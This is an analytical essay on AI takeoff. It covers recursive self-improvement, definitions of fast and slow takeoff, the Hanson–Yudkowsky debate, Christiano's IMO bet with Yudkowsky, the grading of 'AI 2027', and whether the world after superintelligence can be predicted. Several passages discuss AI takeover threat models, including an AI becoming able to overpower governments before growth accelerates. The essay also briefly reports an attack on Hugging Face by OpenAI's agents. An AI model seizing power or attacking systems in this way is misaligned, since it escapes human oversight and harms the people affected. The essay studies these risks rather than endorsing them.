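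*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes another argument against an explosion, made by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and their economic model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. If the units are points on Epoch's index, the rising cost alone is weak evidence, because each point requires about 17% more computing power than the one before if efficiency doesn't change. The cost could therefore rise even while the loop was getting stronger.

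A loop that can't sustain acceleration can still make progress much faster. In Jones's model, if the supply of people and computers keeps growing at its usual rate, a loop with a strength of 0.5 eventually doubles the pace of progress, a strength of 0.6 makes it 2.5 times as fast, and 0.8 makes it five times as fast. In each case the pace then levels off. METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is therefore compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop is too weak to sustain acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction, and adds that a loop can become strong enough to sustain itself before any acceleration is visible.

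A feedback loop that is strong enough at first may weaken later. If AI can improve only one of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, the whole system can at most become twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect limited growth spurts of this kind because AI will probably help most with improvements that are easy to test. They also think AI may get much better at optimising software without improving as much at other economically valuable work, so even sustained acceleration in software might not spread to the wider economy.

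Two kinds of results could show that the speed-up compounds. A controlled experiment could find that each additional index point raises total research effort by more than the amount r requires. Or a company's progress could keep accelerating for several years after it stops adding people and computers. No leading company is likely to stop adding them voluntarily, but a shortage of chips or electricity might create similar conditions.

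Measurements at a single company could miss a feedback loop that runs through the whole industry. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, companies that share their improvements can sustain acceleration together even when none could alone. Even if Anthropic's own loop were too weak to sustain acceleration, researchers would still need to find out how quickly its discoveries reach other companies and how much it gains from theirs.

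## Disputes about whether takeoff would be sudden or gradual

Even people who agree that AI research will eventually accelerate itself disagree about how sudden the result would be. They argue about "fast takeoff", "hard takeoff" or "foom", and each phrase can refer to any of four different questions.

| Question | Sudden | Gradual | What a forecast has to specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long does takeoff last? | Days | Decades | A start and an end |
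| Does progress break from its earlier trend? | It jumps | It follows the old curve or bends smoothly | A measure, and a curve fitted beforehand |
| Who takes off? | One project | The whole economy | The leader's share of output, or its lead in months |
| Do warning signs come first? | None | Years of them | Which events count, and how early |

Bostrom's terms in *Superintelligence* describe only how long a takeoff lasts. In the version quoted by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, so a takeoff of three weeks fits none of the categories. The end point is also unclear. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi distinguishes the date when a system with certain abilities exists, the date when it affects the physical world, and the point of no return, after which human decisions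 can't change the outcome. These dates could be years apart.

A takeoff can be short without breaking any trend. If the work machines can do has doubled every month for years and keeps doing so, it will go from matching what humans can do to about 1,000 times as much in ten months. A takeoff can also be long despite a break in the trend, for example if a single discovery doubled machine ability overnight but led to nothing more for twenty years. A takeoff confined to one secretive laboratory could still be gradual, and one that transformed every company could take only weeks if the technique were available to everybody.

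Warning signs can also precede an abrupt change. Physicists published the discovery of nuclear fission in early 1939, more than six years before the first atomic bomb. In Sandberg's linear takeover model, the change is steady, but people get little warning of it.

### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject in a long series of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. The company keeps its improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

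Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and the tools never made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson thought a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do better.

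Yudkowsky preferred to compare AI with the appearance of animal brains and human brains rather than with Engelbart's tools, which helped people think but didn't change their brains. Later in the debate he predicted that, within weeks or hours, a single AI would become vastly more capable than anything else around. Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up, as in the earlier growth modes he had described, probably because of software copies of human brains. He also forecast that output would double within weeks. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk, describes both men as expecting very fast change eventually. They disagreed mainly about whether a single AI or the whole economy would take off.

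Hanson and Yudkowsky sometimes didn't notice that they were using the same word differently. In a post titled "Friendliness Factors", Hanson listed factors that let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest, such as unequal resources and designs that depend on a few crucial choices. Yudkowsky objected that he himself used "Friendly" to describe an AI's values, and that an AI could be far more powerful than anyone else and still treat people well. He thought "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been a better title. After Hanson reworded a sentence, Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list.

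The remaining disagreement was factual. Yudkowsky gave most weight to how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would accumulate an advantage faster than human teams with good tools. He also thought that information now leaks between competitors so easily that no one stays far ahead.

The evidence so far favours Hanson on leaks. Early in 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the gap between the top American AI companies at zero to two months. But people were still doing most of the research then, and Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens when AI systems do it. A two-month lead could be worth much more in that case.

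Yudkowsky has since changed his mind about what would cause a sudden takeoff. According to AISafety.info, he now thinks that ordinary improvements by people may produce large enough leaps in capability before AI systems start improving themselves. Evidence that the feedback loop from self-improvement is weak would therefore no longer count much against his prediction.

### Can anyone measure Bostrom's ratio?

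Bostrom models a system's rate of improvement as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. An observed rate gives only the ratio of the two, which isn't enough to calculate how long takeoff would last. If a system gains ten points in a year, its developers may have put in 100 units of effort at 10 units per point, or 1,000 units at 100 per point. Forecasting the next year's gain requires knowing optimization power and recalcitrance separately.

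Optimization power is the easier one to measure. Researchers can count staff and computing power, but to add them together, they need to know how easily one can replace the other. Estimates range from easily to not at all.

Recalcitrance is harder to measure because it requires a unit of intelligence. Even for computer chips, where the data are good, the choice of unit reverses the result. Recalcitrance rose 18-fold when measured per doubling of the transistor count, but fell sharply when measured per transistor. Researchers also calculate recalcitrance by dividing past effort by past gains, so it fits any history and can't be used to predict anything until someone states in advance how it will change.

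Salamon and Bostrom's *The Intelligence Explosion* gives four reasons to expect a rapid transition after human-level AI. Software can run faster on faster hardware, developers can copy it cheaply, they can edit and test it precisely, and an AI that improves itself is improving the system that will make the next improvements. The first two reasons, which concern optimization power, are strong because nobody can copy a human researcher. But they don't show how much harder the remaining problems will be, and copying helps every company that has the software.

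### Few insights or many?

In *How Intelligible Is Intelligence?* (2010), Anna Salamon, Stephen Rayhawk and János Kramár asked whether efficient methods for general intelligence follow from a few simple principles, as much of physics does, or whether intelligence is a large collection of special-purpose solutions. The question bears directly on recalcitrance. They thought evidence from biology and AI could constrain the answer, but only weakly.

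If intelligence needs only a few principles, a small team might find the last missing one and jump ahead. If it needs thousands of separate solutions, progress should be smoother, and a large community should beat a small team. This difference underlies Hanson's remark about small insights.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues studied how AI training became more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They could account for a nearly 7,000-fold gain, and traced most of it to one change, the move from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This gives some support to the view that a few insights matter a great deal, at least for efficiency at large scale.

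The transformer didn't lead to a local takeoff. Google researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI and others built their models on it. Even a decisive insight gives one project a lasting lead only if the project can keep it secret or use it before others catch up. Nor would takeoff have to be gradual if intelligence needs thousands of small insights, because a million AI researchers might find them all in a few months. Knowing whether intelligence depends on a few large insights or many small ones would improve forecasts of takeoff but couldn't settle them.

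### Christiano's test with world output

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, proposed defining takeoff speed by economic growth. In a slow takeoff, as AI Impacts quotes him, world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output currently grows by about 3% a year, a rate at which it doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year.

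Under this definition, takeoff is slow if output doubles over four years before it doubles in one year, but "before" is ambiguous. If output doubles in a year, and the economy was already growing, then output more than doubled over the four years ending on the same day. Some four-year doubling must therefore have ended slightly earlier, so if it only had to end first, nearly every takeoff would count as slow. To distinguish slow takeoffs from fast ones, the definition must require the four-year doubling to end before the one-year doubling begins.

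A "slow" takeoff on this reading would still be dramatic. If the growth rate doubled every year, from 3% to 6%, 12%, 24%, 48%, 96% and 192%, output would more than double over the four years when growth rose from 6% to 48%. The first one-year doubling would start just afterwards. This takeoff would count as slow, even though the economy would go from ordinary growth to nearly tripling in a year within six years. If the growth rate tripled every year instead, output would rise by only about 60% in the four years before the first one-year doubling began, so the takeoff would count as fast.

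The test goes wrong if AI becomes powerful enough to take control before economic growth speeds up. A company's AI might improve steadily for ten years while the company uses it mainly for research and regulators keep it out of most industries. The AI could then become capable of overpowering any government while world output is still growing by 3% a year. If output doubles in the following year, takeoff counts as fast, despite ten years of gradual progress. If the AI takes control and output collapses, neither doubling happens, so takeoff counts as neither fast nor slow. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, makes a similar argument against using output to define takeoff speed. He thinks people will probably lose the ability to change course before growth accelerates.

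The test can mislead even when AI isn't kept out of the economy. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 1% of output and quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output grows by 6% in the first year, 14% in the second, 42% in the third and 113% in the fourth. When the first one-year doubling begins, output has risen by only about two-thirds over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast under the test, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout.

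Tom Davidson's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy instead defines takeoff by what AI can do. Takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when AI could automate all of them. Delays in adoption don't affect this measure, but somebody has to judge what AI "could readily" do, whereas statisticians already publish figures for world output. Davidson's definition is more useful for the case of the company with the decisive AI, but Christiano's may be better for someone who wants to know how long workers will have to adapt.

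AI Impacts applied a generalised version of Christiano's test to the past, looking for times when output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found that this probably last happened before 3000 BC, and that it probably also happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC. A fast takeoff would therefore be very unusual by historical standards, though estimates of output for such early periods are too uncertain for these two cases to be convincing.

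Christiano now expects a much more abrupt takeoff than people usually associate with him. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) argues that AI capabilities will probably improve much faster within a year or two, as AI automates AI research. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026), Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. At 3% a year, world output rises by about 13% in four years, far short of doubling, so if such a system arrived on that schedule and output then doubled within a year, takeoff would be fast by his own definition. There would still have been warning signs, since his lectures treat the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as one.

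### How often technology jumps

History offers some evidence on whether progress breaks from its trend. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported on a search for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends. The researchers fitted a curve to each trend's past and measured each jump by the number of years it would have taken at the earlier rate. They found ten events that were robustly worth more than a century of progress on some measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, the steamship *Great Eastern* and a material that became superconducting at a much higher temperature than any before it.

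The size of a jump depends on the curve fitted to earlier progress. Suppose a record stands at 100 and has been rising by about 1 a year, and the next year it reaches 250. That is 149 years ahead of a straight-line trend, but if the trend is growth of 1% a year, the jump is about 91 years and falls below the threshold of a century.

Whether a jump appears also depends on which quantity is measured. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per kilogram, but the researchers found no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar. A jump on one measure needn't matter much. For example, the *Great Eastern* was far larger than any earlier ship but failed commercially.

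Ten large jumps show that abrupt progress happens, but they don't give a probability for AI. The researchers studied some trends because people had suggested that they seemed to contain jumps, so jumps this large are probably rarer in technology as a whole. Estimating the probability for AI also requires deciding whether AI is more like superconductors, where a new material can suddenly beat all the others, or like the many trends without such a large jump. Either comparison requires a measure of AI's capabilities, and measures such as the time horizon and Epoch's index can differ on whether a new model is a jump.

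### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed takeoff in late 2021 and looked for a prediction they disagreed on. They settled on one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly six-problem competition for secondary school students. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* early in 2022. He put the probability of an AI winning a gold medal at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. The AI had to exist before the competition and work under its time limits. Christiano also put the probability of an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth, below 4%.

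Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding even this disagreement. Yudkowsky had proposed several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling in four years and someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano didn't expect that much spending on a single model either, at least until after people had faced the main dangers of AI. A bet on economic growth would have addressed their dispute more directly, but it was hard to arrange for Yudkowsky to be paid if he won, because he expected the world to end at around that time.

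In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced experimental models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Some readers doubted that the result met the terms of the bet, which Christiano had based on an existing challenge with stricter rules. The deadline had also caused confusion. Yudkowsky had once said "by the end of 2025", but Christiano explained on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he wanted the bet to depend on an AI built before the competition. Christiano nevertheless confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. Neither model solved the sixth problem, which was consistent with Christiano's 4% forecast.

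Christiano had calculated beforehand how much credit the winner should get. If the two forecasts are taken as exact, Yudkowsky's 16% was twice Christiano's 8%, so the gold medal is one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor. Someone who trusted the two men equally before the result should trust Yudkowsky's forecast twice as much as Christiano's after it. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92% to 84% in Christiano's favor, or about an eighth of a bit. But both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, and a forecaster who said 50% would have beaten them both.

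The inference from the forecasts to takeoff is even weaker. Christiano had said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort than on the smooth growth of models. But he had also said that the bet had little bearing on how much companies would invest before a singularity, or on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had worked on automated proofs. He said it mostly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in.

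The path to the gold medal doesn't look like a sudden, local takeoff. Two companies reached the same score at the same time, and Google DeepMind's systems had reached the silver standard a year earlier. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals revealed little even about progress in mathematics. The five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. If the fifth problem had been slightly harder, Yudkowsky would have lost the bet even though the models were just as good.

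### Grading "AI 2027"

A detailed scenario contains many more predictions than a single bet does. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues describe month by month how AI might automate coding, then AI research, and reach superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says that detail makes a scenario less likely to be true as a whole but gives people specific hypotheses to examine. Fifteen independent predictions that are each 90% likely have only about a 21% chance of all coming true. Asking whether the scenario "came true" therefore makes little sense, and Kokotajlo and colleagues instead ask how fast events are following it.

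In early 2026 they compared their numerical predictions for 2025 with the results and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
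| METR's 80% time horizon | A central curve from their model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

The last result would have been 0.66 times if AI Futures Project had used its originally published curve, which contained an error. The overall figure also depends on how the results are averaged. Averaging over categories of prediction gives 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. AI Futures Project prefers categories because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which would otherwise dominate the result. This choice is reasonable, though the group made it while grading its own work.

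The scenario's takeoff runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 to stretch the timeline gives 32 and 51 months, which would put takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. The final estimate is later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it also accounts for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff.

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 65% because it leaves out some expired predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which the scenario had done badly. The August update also records clear misses. China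 had apparently not merged its AI projects, and a survey showed no rise in how important the public considers AI, though the update says this may be a poor measure.

METR's report on Anthropic then had a much larger effect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from it that AI speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which puts this measure five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. They now all think that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) cites a sceptic who thinks METR's heavily redacted report leaves out too much. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds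 that AI's performance on real tasks inside OpenAI is falling further behind the scenario. Progress may well be ahead of the scenario on one measure and behind it on another, in which case no single percentage describes its pace.

Grading can show whether particular quantities are rising about as fast as predicted. The 2025 results are evidence against predictions that AI would stall that year. They provide little evidence about takeoff, because the scenario's takeoff starts in 2027, and someone who expects decades of steady progress could have made nearly the same predictions for 2025. Some of the scenario's claims cannot be graded at all. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* points out that nobody can grade a claim that a model shares its developers' goals until something goes wrong.

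Kokotajlo and Lifland have directly forecast how long takeoff would last, measured from fully automated coding to superintelligence. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff could forecast twenty years. The period starts when the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Outsiders can't observe a preference that the company never has to act on, so they would need a substitute measure, such as whether AI systems can complete a fixed set of coding projects without help.

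## Whether the future beyond superintelligence can be predicted

Forecasts of takeoff end when superintelligence arrives, but Vinge's best-known claim is about what comes after. He stated it more strongly in some places than in others. His 1993 essay said that science fiction writers who extrapolated carefully now saw "an opaque wall across the future". He had faced this problem himself when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the reference site Arbital, quotes the editor John Campbell's rejection letter: "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." But the same passage describes the singularity as a place where "new models must be applied", which is a weaker claim because a new model might work.

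People who call the future after superintelligence unpredictable may mean any of three things:

- Nobody can predict anything about it.
- Nobody can predict in detail what a mind smarter than their own will do.
- Forecasts become less accurate as change speeds up.

### A better player's moves

The usual argument for total unpredictability comes from chess and concerns Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to Yudkowsky's summary in his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, you must play at Deep Blue's level to predict its moves, because anyone who could predict them could make the same moves and play just as well.

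In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof by contradiction that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

The proof covers only precise and consistent prediction of specific actions. Even a beginner can predict Deep Blue's move when only one is legal, and Yampolskiy accepts that people may do better than chance. Someone could also predict every move by running an exact copy of the program, so "as smart" has to include whatever tools the predictor uses. That makes the claim nearly true by definition. If an unaided person did predict every decision, people would conclude that the machine wasn't smarter, so no result could refute the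 claim.

The proof leaves open whether the result of the decisions can be predicted. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky can't tell the two players' skill apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for both. Yet he expects Kasparov to win, and a loss would count against his belief that Kasparov is the better player. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving through a strange city can be confident of reaching the airport without knowing any of the turns the friend will take.

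A spectator can be 99% sure that Deep Blue will beat an amateur and still have almost no chance of predicting the moves. If the spectator gives each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance at every turn, the chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is about one in 10^52.

Arbital's article makes the point with an imaginary program, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities the spectator assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The spectator therefore makes the same forecast of each move for both programs, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a surprising move, the spectator probably missed something, but a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The article uses "Vingean uncertainty" to mean being less confident about a stronger player's moves but more confident about where they lead. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the same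 reasoning to an AI that builds its successor. The AI has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. Good's intelligence explosion would involve this problem in every generation.

### What the chess reply assumes

The passenger can predict arrival at the airport because he knows the friend wants to go there. If the friend were a kidnapper, good driving would make arrival at the airport less likely. No rules define a new mind's goal the way the rules of chess define the players' goal. Dan Clemmensen made this objection to Hanson in July 1998, when Hanson offered a mathematical paper as an example of prediction beyond the singularity. Clemmensen found the paper well reasoned but said it rested on unsupported assumptions about the superintelligence's structure and motives.

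People can predict some of what a superintelligence would do without knowing its goal. Arbital's example is a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. An engineer could work out that the cables carry power efficiently even without knowing what the power is for. Since most goals require energy and materials, one can guess that a superintelligence would try to obtain both. This is a prediction, but it doesn't cover how the superintelligence would use them, which matters most to everyone else.

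A chess game can also end in only three ways, all known beforehand. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth would be able to do, although they had the same kind of brain. A tenth-century general might have guessed correctly which side would win a battle between armies from the two centuries, but he could not have given a probability for the invention of radio because he had no concept of radio. Even when goals are known, people can predict only outcomes they can describe.

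### The 1998 exchange

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and 13 did. They mostly attacked Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. In his reply, Vinge noted that people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that machines could match human minds. An open discussion followed from 6 to 20 September on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists.

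In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes at length, Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He added that if several independent agents competed, economics would predict some of their behaviour. People would create the first superintelligence, he reasoned, so they could influence its values, which would then shape the world. Forecasters could therefore list the values that the most influential people might hold at the time and work out what kind of world each would lead to.

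The last prediction is the most ambitious and the least certain. It requires the creators to give the machine the values they intend, and Bostrom treated failing to do this as a serious mistake rather than the normal outcome. He also conceded that people might know a superintelligence's values without being able to work out which world would best satisfy them.

The physicist Michael Nielsen argued for predicting by exclusion, since the laws of physics rule out some futures regardless of what anyone wants. Vinge claimed that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly at all, and that a creature that can should be able to grasp at least the general nature of a more capable mind.

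In an open discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hal Finney argued that much simpler creatures can predict human behaviour. He pointed out that butterflies avoid people and that lice and cockroaches thrive among them. Insects predict people well enough, but only in the few respects their instincts cover. Such predictions can fail, because nothing in a cockroach's past prepared it for the invention of insecticide.

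Vinge reduced his claim to two points, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that it would lead to progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the mild form and still thought it very credible. His intuition favoured the strong form, but he admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and that a more level-headed view seemed increasingly plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, but would draw on extraordinarily good intuition.

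In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), Hanson accepted that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable". Nine days later he gave up on a focused debate, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That complaint is a little harsh, since Vinge's second point also concerns understanding. But Vinge gave no way to measure how understandable progress is, so the mild form of his claim is not yet defined.

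Vinge was more specific about the period before superintelligence. He suggested watching how people built very large software systems. If they kept to deterministic software engineering, he would bet that complexity would halt progress. If they turned to non-deterministic methods that resembled biology, the singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years it might be best to describe the most powerful systems in biological terms. Neural networks began to dominate AI research about fourteen years later. This was good foresight, but it concerned events before superintelligence, so it isn't evidence about whether anyone can predict what comes after.

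### Hope and fear behind an opaque wall

Someone who believes that nothing about the future after superintelligence is predictable can consistently call human extinction or a world without disease possible, but not likely or unlikely. Vinge nevertheless predicted in his 1993 essay that the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived. He had also once suggested that any goal people could state and objectively measure might then be attainable, though in 1998 he granted that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that are unattainable. He was open about the inconsistency, remarking that he liked to speculate about the posthuman world after acknowledging that he had no business doing so.

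Assigning equal probability to each outcome doesn't help, because the result depends on how the outcomes are divided. With two outcomes, survival and extinction, extinction gets 50%. With three (people flourish, people survive in misery, people die out), it gets 33%. Choosing between these lists requires some knowledge of the future, which the strong claim rules out.

People who believe the future after superintelligence is totally unpredictable can't argue that superintelligence is dangerous because nobody knows what it would do. That conclusion follows only if the unknown outcomes are worse, on average, than the future without superintelligence, which is itself a prediction. Bostrom also noted that if people can't anticipate any effect of their present actions on the world after the singularity, they have no reason to try to make the singularity go well.

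The weaker claim, that a superintelligence's specific actions can't be predicted, is compatible with expecting either a good or a bad outcome. A chess player can be sure of losing to Deep Blue without knowing how, and people could likewise expect to lose a conflict with a superintelligence. Yampolskiy can therefore accept this claim and still predict that all sufficiently intelligent agents will pursue certain intermediate goals.

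His conclusion that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible doesn't follow, though. A programmer who can't predict a chess program's moves can still prove that it will never make an illegal one, because the proof covers every move the program could make. Safety in the outside world may be too hard to define or prove this way, but unpredictability would not be the reason.

### Measuring how far ahead people can see

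In *Re: The Singularity*, a July 1998 message, Hanson asked whether forecasts about 2098 made in 1998 would be no more accurate, on average, than forecasts an ancestor had made in 1898. His correspondent answered "Essentially, yes", assuming that 2098 came after the singularity, and exempted only the laws of physics. Their exchange gives the strong claim a clear meaning, but nobody can test it until superintelligence exists. Of the three claims, only the one about declining accuracy can be tested now.

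Testing whether the future can be predicted requires a way to score forecasts. A common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Researchers can average the scores of forecasts made one, two, five and ten years ahead and compare each average with a simple baseline, such as how often similar events happened in the past. The prediction horizon is the range at which forecasters stop beating the baseline.

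Some systems can't be predicted in detail beyond a certain point, however skilled the forecaster. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. The uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold with every bounce, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces. Measuring the starting position 25 times as precisely would extend the forecast by only two bounces. Even so, anyone can predict that the ball will eventually roll to the bottom of the table.

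Other prediction horizons lengthen as methods improve. In *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (2015), Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet report that the range of skilful weather forecasts had grown by about a day per decade.

Long-range forecasts of human affairs are much rarer. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the time range grew on the topics where expertise gave no advantage. How far ahead people can predict therefore depends on the kind of question, so it makes little sense to speak of a single horizon for the whole future.

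To test whether faster change shortens how far ahead people can predict, researchers would have to compare forecasts of similar difficulty that were made in different years but looked equally far ahead. If two-year forecasts about AI became steadily less accurate while those about slower-moving subjects didn't, that would support the claim.

Even if forecasters could predict less far ahead than before, that wouldn't show that an opaque wall lies ahead. Suppose they can predict progress over the next three doublings of METR's time horizon. At the doubling time of 196 days that METR measured for models since 2019, their range would be about 19 months. At the 89 days it measured since 2024, their range would be only about nine months. That is less than half as long, but they could still foresee the same amount of progress.

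### Surprised forecasters

The best available comparison of AI forecasts with results comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 near-term questions out of the tournament's 172. The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall.

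Superforecasters and experts were both surprised by AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that occurred, compared with 24.6% for experts. AI's gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad surprised them most. Superforecasters had put its probability at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%, for Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84. One such miss proves little, since an event with a true probability of 2.3% happens about once in 43 times. Several misses are stronger evidence, but weaker than the same number of independent misses would be, because the AI questions all depended on the same wave of progress.

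Later surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute had similar results. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026), the institute judged from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The institute also found that by the spring of 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

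But forecasters have sometimes expected too much. Events in 2025 moved more slowly than in the "AI 2027" scenario, and Metaculus users have repeatedly pushed back their predicted date for weakly general AI.

A horizon doesn't by itself cause surprises, because forecasters who knew they couldn't see three years ahead would give very wide ranges, and results would seldom fall outside them. Repeated surprise means that the ranges were too narrow or in the wrong place. Beyond a real horizon, forecasters can only widen their ranges, but if they have a steady bias, they can also shift the ranges and become more accurate.

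The two cases may look identical at first. The table shows how far a benchmark score ended above or below forecasts made three years earlier by two imaginary forecasters.

| Round | Forecaster with a steady bias | Forecaster beyond the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 | +8 |
| 2 | +10 | +10 |
| 3 | +9 | −12 |
| 4 | +9 | +3 |

After two rounds, both forecasters might decide to add nine points to every future forecast. This would remove the first forecaster's error in rounds three and four, but the second forecaster's errors would become −21 and −6, worse than without the correction.

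The AI record resembles the first two rows of this table. It includes few independent results, and most of the forecasts come from the same few years. AI experts assigned higher probabilities than superforecasters to what happened, which suggests that some of the superforecasters' error was avoidable. But the experts may always be more optimistic about AI, and their forecasts happened to be more accurate this time.

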